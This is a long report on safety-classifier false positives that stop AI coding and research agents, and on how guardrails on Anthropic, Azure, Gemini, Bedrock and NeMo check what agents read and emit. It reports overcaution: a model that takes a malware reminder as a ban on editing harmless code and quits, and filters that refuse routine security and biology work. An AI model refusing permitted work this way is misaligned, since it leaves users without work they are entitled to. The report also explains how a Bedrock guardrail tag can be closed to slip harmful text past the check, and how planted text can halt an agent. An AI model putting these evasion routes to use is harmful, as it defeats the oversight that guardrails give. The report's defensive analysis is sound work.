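A tracker run by yurukusa lists at least 25 complaints about usage-policy blocks from 18 to 27 May 2026, or just under 1% of the roughly 2,800 entries opened in the GitHub repository in those ten days. That total is an estimate based on GitHub's sequential numbering. The tracker dates entry 60366 to 18 May and entry 62061 to 24 May, which works out to about 280 entries a day. The percentage is a share of what people report on GitHub, not of the tasks they run. Some of the 25 complaints may also describe the same fault, since GitHub's bot had grouped several as duplicates. Anthropic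 had not commented on any of them when yurukusa compiled the list.

### What the coding agents had read

ClawdBytes' *Claude Code's Phantom Policy Blocks Are Frustrating Developers* (2026) describes a Hacker News post of 26 April by someone who wanted help checking a Firefox settings file and restyling the browser. The settings came from arkenfox, a project that reduces tracking and data collection in Firefox. The user's session ran the project's update script with the option "-h", which only prints its help text. The service immediately returned an error that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy".

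The timing suggests that the help text triggered the block, but the settings file was probably in the context too. ClawdBytes suspects a keyword filter that reacts to words such as "disabling" and "blocking". Anthropic's published classifiers are trained language models, not keyword lists, so one word is unlikely to trigger a block. A whole file about switching off a browser's reporting might raise the score more, since malware also disables monitoring. Running the same help command in an empty session would have shown whether the help text alone was enough.

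The link between reading and blocking is clearer in issue 61185 in the Claude Code repository. According to yurukusa, a command run during routine system administration printed a 17,000-line blocklist into the session and set off the filter. A blocklist names the sites or addresses that a computer should refuse to contact, so this one may have been full of references to malware and fraud. Administrators read such lists to keep those threats out.

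It's unclear from this case whether the list's content or its length caused the block. At five tokens a line, the list's 17,000 lines would be 85,000 tokens, over four times the length at which Anthropic's researchers cut off text in their main tests of the small probe that screens traffic. yurukusa advises users to print only the first 200 lines of such files. If several short extracts each passed in a new session, length would be the more likely cause.

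yurukusa also lists a case in which the agent was loading firmware onto circuit boards and setting eFuses, tiny switches in a chip that can be set only once. yurukusa's explanation is that security terms build up in the context until a harmless message such as "flash the remaining boards" tips the score over the limit. But in a later guide, yurukusa, in *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, tells users that vocabulary does not drive the June blocks, which occurred on ordinary edits, a Git status command and even "hi". Anthropic may have changed its classifier in between, or the two explanations may just be guesses from different sets of complaints. yurukusa also sells a monthly digest about such problems, which is a reason for some caution.

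In *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations*, the user whose repair of more than 160 mis-encoded files in Cursor was blocked also describes two other blocks. One followed a request to document a session of testing and deploying automated trading software. The other came as the agent was about to clean up test files, write up its findings and save the changes. Neither task was about file encodings, so the mis-encoded files may not have caused the first block.

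Another possible trigger appears in the agent's notes from before the last block. The agent had been trying to get a settings file into a trading simulator's sandbox, an isolated set of folders that the simulator wipes before each run. It listed several alternative paths it had tried and described how the sandbox kept files out. This was ordinary debugging, but an attacker trying to defeat a sandbox would use much of the same language.

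The encoding could still have played a part. The faulty files were in UTF-16, and a program that reads UTF-16 text as UTF-8 finds a null character next to almost every English letter. Such a file might look to a classifier like binary data or deliberately disguised text. In *Latest upgrade / Request blocked by Anthropic / Linux 3.4.20*, Cursor staff recall seeing blocks after someone put huge binary files into a prompt. In *We are unable to complete this request because it was blocked*, they recall a game project that used words such as "explode" and "destroy". These recollections describe what was in the prompts but don't establish what caused the blocks.

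Cursor's staff told the user with the encoding problem that Anthropic's filter had blocked the request and they had no further detail. They recommended trying again in a new chat, because the same content sometimes passes on a later attempt, and repairing the files in groups of 10 to 20 to help find the trigger. If results vary this much, one successful retry is weak evidence that the user's last change fixed the problem. If the filter blocked a request half the time whatever the user changed, a user who removed one file and tried again would have a 50% chance of wrongly blaming that file. Five successes in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

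Some of the Opus 4.7 blocks in Cursor may have been unrelated to users' files. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a user reports getting the error on every interaction with the model. In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, someone building a simple web calculator reports the same trouble and calls it "clearly a bug". A block on every request suggests a technical fault, or a reaction to something Cursor sends each time, such as its own instructions to the model. Neither would explain the encoding case, because Opus 4.7 had worked on that project for hours before the first block.

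### Refusals caused by a malware reminder

Other complaints from the same period involved no filter. Anthropic's software attached a reminder to each file Claude read, telling the model to consider whether the file was malware. In *Regression*, a Hacker News thread, a developer describes the effect on code-writing tasks in Claude Managed Agents, a version of the service in which Anthropic runs the agent. The model spent time and tokens examining each file and concluded it was harmless. It then took the reminder as a ban on writing or changing any code, and quit. Anthropic charged the developer's company for each of these sessions.

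The reminder was presumably meant to stop the model from improving malware, but the model applied the ban to harmless files too. The fix was to reword or remove the reminder. Loosening a classifier would not have helped, because none had blocked anything. One person in the thread suggested removing the reminder without Anthropic's help, by deleting the text from the program or filtering it out before it reached the model.

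When another participant told Claude that the code wasn't malware, Claude agreed and stopped scanning the files. The reminder could also have made filter blocks more likely, since it filled the context with discussion of malware, but none of the reports includes a test of this.

Users easily confuse the two problems. Rentier Digital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* attributes every Claude Code refusal reported in April to the reminder. It describes subagents (agents that another agent starts for part of a job) reading a few files and then writing a polite report on why they couldn't continue. That is a model refusal, unlike the arkenfox case, in which the service returned an API error and the model wrote no explanation. The article also refers to "hundreds of issues", while The Register counted just over 30 about the usage policy, so any estimate of the problem's size depends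 heavily on which failures are included.

### Claude Fable 5 and later changes

Complaints about Claude Fable 5 began within a day of its launch on 9 June. Claburn (2026) collected several for The Register in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. One user couldn't get help editing a résumé for a job in application security, and another wanted to use the model for laboratory management systems unrelated to research. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that the safeguards treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

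Mike Famulare of the Institute for Disease Modeling reported that the input classifier switched him to an older model in the first turn of nearly every Claude Code session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". He said the context held no repository content, tool calls or file reads. The greeting is an unlikely trigger, and Famulare saw the pattern across his whole account, so the cause may have been text that the service adds automatically. Anthropic's checks cover stored memory, for example, though nothing in his report shows that memory was responsible. A user who got the same block after opening a file might well have blamed the file.

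Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on incident response, attack detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. CSO suggested that the classifiers might be detecting cybersecurity as a subject without trying to separate attack from defence. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) doesn't ban any industry or line of business as such, and Anthropic's rules list incident response as benign. The blocks were therefore either classifier errors or part of a deliberately broad safety margin, and a user can't tell which from the error message alone.

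Anthropic acknowledged the problem in June, but its replies covered more than one issue. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised for safeguards that secretly weakened Fable 5's answers to people developing rival language models. Anthropic promised to make these safeguards visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It also told Claburn that it was working to reduce false positives in biological research.

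The company withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June because of US export controls, so the first wave of complaints covers only about four days of use. When the model returned in July, Anthropic changed the safeguards several times:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | A new classifier to stop one way of getting around the cybersecurity safeguards | More blocks on harmless requests in routine coding and debugging |
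| August | Narrower biology rules | About 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks |
| 1 September | New cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1, which may look for vulnerabilities in source code | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |

The September figure is the most relevant to coding agents, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes it both as 60% fewer false positives and as around 60% fewer interventions per session, a count that would include correct blocks. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to a rule change that allows searches for vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 still hands over penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for weaknesses.

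The 60% cut is also measured against "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which probably included the July classifier that had increased false alarms. If there were, for example, 100 interventions per 1,000 sessions at launch and 150 after the July change, a 60% cut would leave 60, which is only 40% below the launch level. The rates of 100 and 150 are invented, since Anthropic publishes the percentage without the underlying rates.

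At launch, Anthropic reported blocks in less than 5% of sessions. This is the closest figure to a base rate, but it includes correct blocks. Some subjects had a higher rate. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Neither figure measures how often the text an agent reads causes a block.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time.

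### Search results and documents on Azure

JDA (2026) reports in *Azure AI Foundry Agent* that staff at a forensic engineering firm, which investigates accidents, used an agent in Microsoft Teams to search an index of past cases. When they asked about forklift accidents, the descriptions triggered Microsoft's violence filter and the response broke off with a streaming error. JDA compared the descriptions to those in court records and insurance claims.

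JDA had set every category to "LOW". It is unclear from the post whether this meant the least filtering or a threshold that catches even low-severity text. JDA also told the agent to use clinical language, which partly helped, but the search results still triggered the filter. The partial improvement suggests that the agent's own wording triggered the filter in some cases. In the rest, the filter may have scanned the search results directly or flagged passages that the agent had copied into its answer.

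Anshika Varshney, a moderator for Microsoft, replied within an hour that this was expected behaviour. Even at the LOW setting, Varshney wrote, the filter could trigger on factual descriptions of injuries regardless of intent or tone. The firm could ask Microsoft to approve weaker filtering, but there was no public application form. In the meantime, the firm could summarise the cases before the agent read them, or give it only fields such as equipment type and findings.

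Varshney describes a rule that covers injuries described for any purpose, so a block on an accident record isn't a false positive under that rule. Yet in the same reply, Varshney recommends these workarounds to reduce "false positives". If Microsoft wants the classifier to block all descriptions of injury, a more accurate one would still block the firm's records, and the firm would need an exemption or a different rule.

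In March, a developer had a less predictable problem with o3-deep-research, an OpenAI model that searches and reads over many rounds before it writes a report. In *Responses API with MCP Tool attached to o3-deep-research is failed*, Muru S (2026) reported running the model on Azure with tools for searching and fetching the company's own files. The log showed the model searching, then fetching files. Some runs finished normally, but others ended with the status "incomplete" and the reason "content_filter", in one case when the file contained only a few company names.

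Karnam Venkata Rajeswari, also a moderator for Microsoft, answered that the filter covers the prompt, the model's internal reasoning, the search queries it writes, the text its tools return and the final answer. This is broader than Microsoft's description of its agent platform, where tool checkpoints are optional, though the research model may run under different rules. If the filter triggers at any step, the service ends the run and discards the reasoning, so the developer can't tell which step triggered it.

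A list of company names contains little that a harm classifier would flag, so the model may have produced the flagged text itself, for example in a query about a lawsuit or an accident at one of the companies. Another forum user, Anish Raj, also considered the model's reasoning the most likely cause, but had no more evidence than Muru S. Something other than a harm classifier may have stopped these runs, because Microsoft's filtering can also check for protected text and the status doesn't show which check was triggered.

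Microsoft gave the two developers opposite advice. Varshney suggested giving the accident agent less of the original text, while Rajeswari suggested giving the research model fuller passages, because short fragments are easier to misclassify. Both suggestions could be right, since a gory narrative and a bare list of names are different problems. But a developer who doesn't know what triggered the filter can't tell which one to follow.

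Someone also described the o3 problem on OpenAI's forum, in *Responses API with Deep Research with MCP Tool*. The model, tools, Azure setup and much of the wording are the same, so this is almost certainly the same case, and a count of forum posts would probably include it twice.

### A large codebase in Gemini

Input size is the most obvious possible cause of a block reported with Google's Gemini 3. In *[Bug Report] Immediate "Content Not Permitted" Error on 300k Token Codebase Input*, a developer loaded about 300,000 tokens of unpublished code into Google AI Studio, a web tool for trying out Gemini models. The input was under the million-token limit, but preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash both rejected it within about three seconds, even when the prompt only asked for an explanation of the code's architecture. The developer had written all the code and had checked it for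 passwords and personal data.

The developer inferred from the speed that an input filter had rejected the code before the model began to answer. That is plausible, but an error in handling a large upload could be just as fast. The developer had also set all the adjustable safety categories to "Block None". If those settings worked, the block came from a check that users can't switch off, or from something other than a harm filter.

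A commenter in the thread attributes the error to an "Ingress Content Safety" layer and says the trigger may have been a false match with malware or an early check for copyrighted text. The commenter gives no evidence for either trigger and isn't identified in the reply as a Google employee. More usefully, the commenter suggests splitting the code into three parts of 100,000 tokens and submitting them separately.

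Repeatedly halving the code would narrow down the cause further. If one file is responsible, the developer can split the code in two, keep the half that Gemini rejects and split it again. After seven rounds, about 2,300 tokens would remain, which may be a single file. If both halves pass at the first split, the block depends either on the total size or on a combination of files from both halves. Padding one half with harmless text up to 300,000 tokens would help show which.

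## What a block does to a running agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to rewrite the login page of a web application. After 39 requests to the model, the agent has edited six files. It then opens an old security test report that contains a working exploit, and includes the report in request 40. A classifier flags the context as a cybersecurity risk, and the service declines the request before the model starts its reply.

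The six edited files are still on the disk, but the job is unfinished. The developer types "continue", and the agent sends request 41, which is request 40 plus that one word. The exploit is still in the context, so the service will probably decline this request too.

### Why "continue" doesn't work

Anthropic tells developers to reset the context after a classifier refusal, either by removing or rewording the turn that caused it or by clearing the whole history. Continuing without a reset "will result in continued refusals". Anthropic says that closing Claude Code and resuming the session later doesn't help, because the saved transcript contains the same text.

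Elsewhere, Anthropic writes only that a repeated request "usually" fails. A retry probably has a better chance if the score was close to the threshold.

Anthropic's sample code for a reset empties the entire list of messages. A chat user might lose a few exchanges this way, but the agent in the login task would lose its record of 39 requests. A new session would have to reread the six files to find out what the agent had already done, and it might open the security report again.

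Claude Code also lets the developer rewind to a point before the agent opened the report, which keeps the earlier history. But the developer has to know which step caused the block, and the refusal includes at most a category and a short explanation, not a file name. Rewinding isn't available in non-interactive runs, which are common for automated jobs. For those runs, Anthropic recommends rewording the prompt in a new session and notes that a different model may also help.

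A new session can fail on its first request. Anthropic's *Model configuration* explains that this request already includes the project's instruction file and Git status, so a project about security or biology can set off the classifier before the user has typed anything unusual. Developers can test for this by starting Claude Code in a safe mode that leaves out the instruction file, although the Git status and folder names still go to the model.

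Text that an agent has read can also cause a filter to block the checks on its actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reads the conversation and decides whether each action is safe enough to run without asking the user. If a safety filter stops that review because of something earlier in the conversation, Claude Code refuses the action. It now tells the agent that the refusal is not a judgement on the action and that the agent should continue with other work. Versions before 2.1.225 sent the same message as when the reviewer rejected an action.

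Anthropic's checks cover files and search results as well as the user's messages, so an outsider could also halt an agent by planting text where the agent will read it.

### How software can misread a block

An agent's program has to recognise a block from the fields in the service's reply, whereas a person can read the error message. Every reply over the web has a status number, where 200 means success and 400 means the service rejected the request as invalid.

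| Check | What the program receives | What it can be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's input and copyright checks | Status 400 | A badly formed request |
| Anthropic's harm classifiers | Status 200 with the stop reason "refusal" | A finished answer |
| Azure's content filter, on a research model | The status "incomplete" with the reason "content_filter" | A run that was too long or lost its connection |
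| Gemini's recitation check | The finish reason RECITATION, in one case with an empty content object | A faulty library or a network error |

Claude Code users can also get a 400 error when a tool's description is invalid or a gateway drops part of the request. A developer who sees only the error number will therefore look for a mistake in the code, as could easily have happened with the blocked licence file in the first section.

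The "refusal" reply is easier to overlook because it isn't an error. Anthropic warns that monitoring based on error rates misses it. In a batch of requests, the service lists refused ones as "succeeded". The reply's category can also remain permanently empty if the refusal doesn't fit a named policy area.

An agent's loop can make this worse. A simple loop runs until the model sends a reply with no tool calls. A refusal before any output contains no tool calls, so the program would treat the task as finished. In the login task, it could report success with an empty final message and half of the page unwritten.

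In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, which runs the agent loop for the developer, a refused turn can also look like a normal one. The session goes idle after either. The refused turn's stop reason can be "end_turn", and the separate field for details can be empty, so Anthropic tells developers to check both fields for the word "refusal".

On Azure, Muru S's program checked the status of each research run in a loop. A program that waited only for a "completed" status would keep checking after the filter had ended the run. Filtered runs are marked "incomplete", but so are answers that reach their length limit, and a program written to handle only the second case might raise the limit and start again. In the same thread, Anish Raj suggested checking the last output item to find where the filter acted, but the most useful items may be missing because the service discards the reasoning from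 a filtered run.

Daniel's legal assistant on Gemini crashed while parsing Google's block response. The response had an empty content object without the usual "role" field, which identifies whose message it is. The program used Vercel's AI SDK, a library that checks the form of replies. The library rejected this one with a type-validation error, and the user saw only a generic message. A developer reading the log could reasonably have blamed the library or a damaged connection, although the reply did contain the word RECITATION.

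Misreading a block as a network fault can waste many tokens. Programs commonly respond to network faults by resending the request, and Claude Code does this up to ten times for temporary failures. Ten retries of Daniel's 255,707-token prompt would make the model process more than 2.5 million input tokens, with the same documents in the context each time.

Errors can also get lost between agents. When a subagent in Claude Code fails, the main agent now receives an error indicating that the subagent stopped early. Before version 2.1.199, it received the error text as the subagent's result. If the subagent's job was to check a folder for bugs, the main agent might then have treated the folder as checked.

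Anthropic recommends that developers log every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and set an alert for the difference between the two counts, which is the number of refusals that no fallback model answered.

### Why a program can't always retry

Claude Code retries only once after an output filter blocks a response, and only if the block comes early in the response. It retries server errors up to two times, even after the model has finished thinking, as long as no text or tool call has begun. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but an overloaded server may recover within seconds, while retrying after a block sends the filter the same context again.

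Once a tool call has begun, a retry could run the same tool twice. Suppose the model's response contains two calls, one that adds a customer to a database and one that writes a confirmation letter. The response breaks off during the second call, after the program has run the first. If the program throws away the response and repeats the request, the model will probably repeat the first call, and the database will contain the customer twice.

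Anthropic gives this reason for not replaying a response after a server error or a dropped connection. Claude Code instead keeps the finished parts, runs the completed tool calls and continues from their results. When a filter stops the response, Claude Code just shows the error. The same danger exists in this case, although Anthropic doesn't mention it.

Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search, run on the company's servers while the model is still responding. If a refusal comes after such a search, a developer who restarts the request on another model pays for the search again. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a way to avoid this, in which the new model continues the partial response and the service doesn't repeat the finished searches.

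### Handing the task to another model

The same model will probably refuse again, so Anthropic's main remedy is fallback, which sends the refused request to another model. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to what the model can do, so an older or weaker model may be allowed to answer a request that Claude Fable 5 can't. With server-side fallback, the service switches models within the same call. In the login task, Opus 4.8 would receive request 40, including the exploit, and could continue from there.

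If the classifier stops the first model before it has written anything, the fallback model simply starts the answer. If the classifier stops it halfway, the result depends on how the program receives the response:

- When the program streams the response, it keeps everything that has arrived. The service inserts a marker, and the fallback model continues from the partial text. It receives only the text, not the first model's thinking or tool calls.
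- When the program waits for the complete response, the service leaves out the partial output, and the fallback model answers from the beginning.

The program must then clean up the history before the next request, because a response from two models can contain parts that the service won't accept.

| Part of the response | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| The fallback marker | Keep it in exactly the same place |
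| Text from either model | Keep |
| Anything after the last marker | Keep |
| Thinking before the last marker | Drop |
| A call to one of the developer's own tools before the last marker | Drop |
| A call to one of Anthropic's server tools before the last marker | Keep it if its result is there, otherwise drop it |

In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) give two reasons for these rules. A tool call that breaks off partway is not valid JSON, so a program can't read it, and one model's thinking can cause an error when another model receives it. The marker has to stay because the service uses its position to check the thinking on either side.

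The rule on the developer's own tools brings back the risk of running a tool twice. If the program runs each tool call as soon as it arrives, it may already have added the customer when the classifier interrupts the response. The program then has to drop that call from the history, which leaves the fallback model with no record of the customer, so it may add the customer again. A program can avoid this by waiting until the response ends before running any tools, and ignoring calls that came before the marker.

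After a handover, the service records which model answered and, for about an hour, sends later requests in the same conversation straight to that model if they have fallback switched on. This "sticky routing" avoids paying each time for an attempt that would predictably fail, since the flagged text is still in the context. For this purpose, the service stores only the model's name and a hash (a short code computed from the opening part of the conversation), not the conversation itself. If a developer removes the security report from the history, the hash should no longer match, and the service would presumably try the original model again.

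One flagged file can therefore move the rest of a task to a less capable model. If the login task needs 200 requests, Opus 4.8 might handle the last 161. The later responses don't contain a marker, because no model declined those requests, so a program that only looks for markers will miss the switch. It has to check the model's name or the usage record. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing, and requests may go to the original model again at any time. In Claude Code, by contrast, the session stays on the fallback model until the user switches back.

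Falling back to another model can still end in a refusal. When Fable 5 or 5.1 declines a biology request in Claude Code, the session moves to Opus 5. But Opus 5 has its own biology classifier and no fallback model for that subject, so any later request its classifier flags is refused. Anthropic warns that substantive biology work will run into this. Declined cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 instead.

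Other settings determine whether an agent can recover without a person. Users can have Claude Code ask before it switches models, but if nobody can answer, as in a non-interactive run, the turn ends with a refusal. A subagent can't ask either, so it fails. For programs that call the API directly, fallback to another model is off until the developer turns it on, and Bricken and colleagues warn that retry buttons and similar features often build their own requests without enabling fallback. If the fallback model is overloaded, the service returns the original refusal, so blocks that fallback normally hides can reappear when the service is busy.

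### What a blocked request costs

Shortly before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic stopped charging for refusals that arrive before any output, according to its *Claude Platform* release notes. It has since started charging again for three categories. The table shows the rules as of September 2026 and the model that takes over from Fable.

| Category | Subject | Fallback model | Charge before any output |
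|---|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware, exploits and similar | Opus 4.8 | No |
| bio | Dangerous biological methods | Opus 5 | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Development of competing AI models | Opus 5 | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Getting the model to reveal its internal reasoning | None | Yes |
| general_harms | Other parts of the usage policy | Not specified | No |

Anthropic also doesn't charge for an early refusal without a category. If the refusal comes partway through a response, the customer pays for the input and for the output so far, whatever the category. If a fallback model then answers, the customer pays for that answer too.

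The charges are meant to make it harder to test ways around the safeguards at scale. Anthropic limits them to the categories in which it measures "low volumes of false positives", presumably so that few customers pay for its mistakes. That would suggest it has found more false positives in cybersecurity, or is less sure how many there are. This fits programmers' complaints, but Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers behind its decision.

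A classifier can block few harmless requests in total and still block a large share of those on one subject. If users send only 1,000 harmless requests a day on a subject and the classifier blocks 200 of them, 20% fail. A toxicologist needs the rate for requests on the subject, but when Anthropic reports its lowest false-positive rates for these categories, it doesn't explain whether it divides by those requests or by all traffic.

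The difference in billing matters more for agents than for chat because an agent's requests are long. If an agent with 150,000 tokens in its context opens a toxicology paper and the biology classifier blocks the request, the customer pays for 150,000 tokens of input and gets an empty reply. If the agent opens an exploit instead and the request is refused, the customer pays nothing. Both requests count towards the customer's rate limit.

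Switching models also costs money. Services keep a processed copy of a long context, called a cache, so that they don't have to reprocess it with each request, but each model needs its own. Bricken and colleagues put the price of writing a new cache at 1.25 times the normal input price, or twice the normal price for a cache that lasts an hour, and the price of reading an existing one at a tenth. For a context of 100,000 tokens, the first request to the new model would cost as much as 125,000 ordinary input tokens, instead of 10,000 with the old model's cache.

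Anthropic refunds the difference through the fallback credit. Server-side fallback applies the credit automatically, but a developer who writes the retry by hand has to return a token from the refusal within five minutes. Apart from the model's name and a few settings, the retry must match the refused request exactly or extend it with the partial response, so a developer who first removes the file that triggered the refusal can't claim the credit. A mismatch produces another 400 error.

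### From hidden to visible safeguards

With all the signals above, the program can at least detect that something has happened. Fable 5's launch version had a hidden safeguard that weakened answers about developing frontier language models and gave no signal. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, Anthropic's long description of the model and its safety tests, as saying that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

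thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the methods that Anthropic listed. The company could change the prompt, use steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activations that push its behaviour in one direction) or add a small set of specially trained weights. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The effect on a few customers is much larger than that average. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent 0.1% of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of their requests. Organisations that develop language models probably send far more traffic than average, which would lower the percentage.

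Researchers objected within hours. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse to keep out competitors.

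Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard by changing a request until the block disappears, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives". It apologised for choosing the hidden safeguard and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and the API would return a reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision in an entry dated 11 June.

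Anthropic's technical argument is plausible, and an agent could automatically probe a visible block with hundreds of variations. But hidden weakening is particularly harmful in agent work. If an agent gets a deliberately poor design at request 50, it may build on that design for the next 150 requests. Nothing triggers the program to stop or switch models, and the developer may spend days looking for a mistake in the code. Users would also find it almost impossible to report false positives, because an engineer with a harmless project would see only a bad answer. Only Anthropic could therefore check whether there were as few false positives as it expected.

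## Applying different checks to what a model reads and what it emits

The agent rewriting a login page stopped because of a security report it had only read. The classifier had scored the whole context for signs of a cyberattack, without separating the model's input from its output. Text entering a model can do different kinds of damage from text leaving it, so each needs its own check.

A tool result can mislead the agent by giving it orders, so a check on tool results should look for instructions to the agent. A tool call can delete files or send data to a stranger, so a check should establish whether the agent may take that action for this user. A harm classifier and a recitation check look for answers that help someone do harm or that reproduce a protected work. An exploit in a security report is not an instruction to the agent, so it is no reason to stop the agent from reading the report.

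AWS, Amazon's cloud company, gave a similar reason for launching a checking service for agents on 16 June 2026. It wrote in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) that each step of an agent's loop has "a different risk profile". Yang also designed AgentTrust to judge only tool calls, leaving toxic language and copyright to other checks.

### Microsoft Foundry's four checkpoints

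Microsoft's Foundry platform lets developers attach different controls to the user's input, the tool call, the tool response and the output. Microsoft checks only the user's input for jailbreaks, which are messages designed to get around a model's rules. It checks both the user's input and the tool response for instructions hidden in documents.

According to Microsoft, the service by default checks both prompts and answers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm when it filters text models, but it checks only prompts for jailbreaks and only answers for protected text and code.

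An agent without its own guardrail (a named set of controls) uses its model's guardrail. The default controls cover only prompts and answers, so a new agent's tool traffic probably goes unscanned until someone adds controls for it. Both tool checkpoints are still in preview, and Microsoft warns that they work with only eight kinds of tool, including Azure AI Search and Browser Automation.

If the service flags a tool call, the tool doesn't run and the agent stops until the user writes again. If it flags a tool response, the agent stops immediately, but the flagged text never enters its memory. This avoids the repeated refusals that occur when a flagged file stays in the context.

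The names of the settings can mislead developers. Foundry's "Low" threshold blocks the most text because it flags content of low severity and above, but Microsoft labels it "least restrictive". Microsoft labels "High", which flags only the most severe content, "most restrictive". JDA, whose agent kept stopping at mentions of forklift accidents, had set every category to "LOW". If "LOW" referred to this threshold, the firm had chosen the strictest filter by mistake.

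Bedrock, AWS's platform for running models, uses the same word to mean the opposite. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter strength of HIGH blocks content even when the classifier has low confidence that it is harmful.

According to Microsoft, most Foundry customers can't delete the violence control on inputs and outputs, but they can change its threshold. According to Microsoft's older documentation, every customer could switch off the checks for protected text and code.

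Microsoft estimates that each checkpoint adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. Checking every call and response in a task with 200 tool calls would therefore add 20 to 40 seconds.

### Selecting text in Amazon Bedrock

A Bedrock guardrail checks different text depending on how the developer calls the model. Through the Converse interface, it checks prompts and the model's written replies. It doesn't check tool results or the arguments that the model generates for a tool call, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*. The guardrail therefore can't block an accident report when a tool returns it, but it also can't catch an instruction hidden in the report at that point.

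With the InvokeModel interface, the guardrail checks the whole prompt by default, but a developer can tag parts of the prompt so that it checks only those. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* gives the example of a prompt that combines the developer's instructions, search results from trusted documentation and a user's question. The developer can tag only the question, which also makes the check faster and cheaper.

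An attacker who knows the tag that marks text for the guardrail to check can close the tag in a message and add harmful text after it, which the guardrail won't check. AWS therefore recommends using a new random tag suffix for every request.

The tags also keep the filter from mistaking a developer's instructions for an attacker's attempt to override them. The two look alike because both tell the model how to behave. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends tagging the user's text for this reason.

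Converse has a similar way to mark text, but AWS's page on it is inconsistent. AWS first says that the guardrail skips all unmarked text, then gives an example in which a word filter still checks it. Other software can also change the default. For example, agentgateway, a program that passes requests to models, sends tool results to a Bedrock guardrail unless the developer narrows the selection.

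Leaving tool results unchecked reduces false positives, but it also leaves the agent unprotected against instructions hidden in those results. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* provides sample code that checks the user's input, each tool call and each tool result. A developer can use a different guardrail for each tool, such as a strict content filter for web search and a personal-data check for a customer database.

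When this code flags a tool result, it replaces the text with a short error message and the agent carries on. The login agent would have lost the security report but could have continued its task. Oddly, the sample submits tool results under the label "OUTPUT", so the guardrail applies its rules for model answers to text that the model is about to read. A developer who copies the code should check that those rules suit tool results.

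### NVIDIA's rails

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library calls its checks "rails", and its *Architecture Overview* lists five kinds. Input rails check the user's message, retrieval rails filter or rewrite passages from a knowledge base before they enter the prompt, and dialog rails steer the conversation. Execution rails check what goes into and comes out of tools, and output rails check the model's response.

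Applying different checks to what a model reads and what it emits is close to having one check per channel, but it doesn't automatically cover every tool result. NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* warns that tool messages bypass the input rails. In its example, a user asks for a share price, and the developer has instructed the model to include the client's ID. A tool returns "BOMB ME" as the ID. The model repeats it along with the price if there are only input rails, but the user gets a refusal if there is an output rail.

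A check for harmful help should have let the answer through, because a strange client ID doesn't help anyone build a bomb. The refusal also kept the user from getting the share price. NVIDIA presents this refusal as the safe result, and the example does show that the output rail can catch text that never passed through the input rails.

A newer, experimental engine, IORails, has separate rails for tool calls and tool results, but developers have to switch it on. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, a call must name a tool that the developer declared, and its arguments must have the declared form. This is a limited permission check. It can stop a call to an undeclared "delete_database" tool, but if the tool is declared, it can't stop a call that the user never wanted.

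The rail for tool results checks that each result answers an earlier call and has a valid format, but it doesn't check for harmful content or hidden instructions. A response that contains only tool calls also skips the output rails, so code that an agent writes to a file may get no content check. If a developer misspells a rail's name, the library can fall back to the standard engine with only a warning in the log.

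### Flagging text without blocking it

A service can annotate text instead of blocking it. It passes the text on with a note of what it found, and the developer's program decides what to do. AWS's June service, InvokeGuardrailChecks, only annotates. It returns a score from 0 to 1 for each check, and AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* suggests that the program could then block the text, try again or send it to a person for review.

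One weakness of the service when used with agents is that it has no label for text that comes from tools. AWS's *Concepts* lists only three source labels, which are system, user and assistant. A program that submits a web page as "user" text therefore loses the record of where the text came from. Developers can partly compensate by running only the prompt-injection check on tool results.

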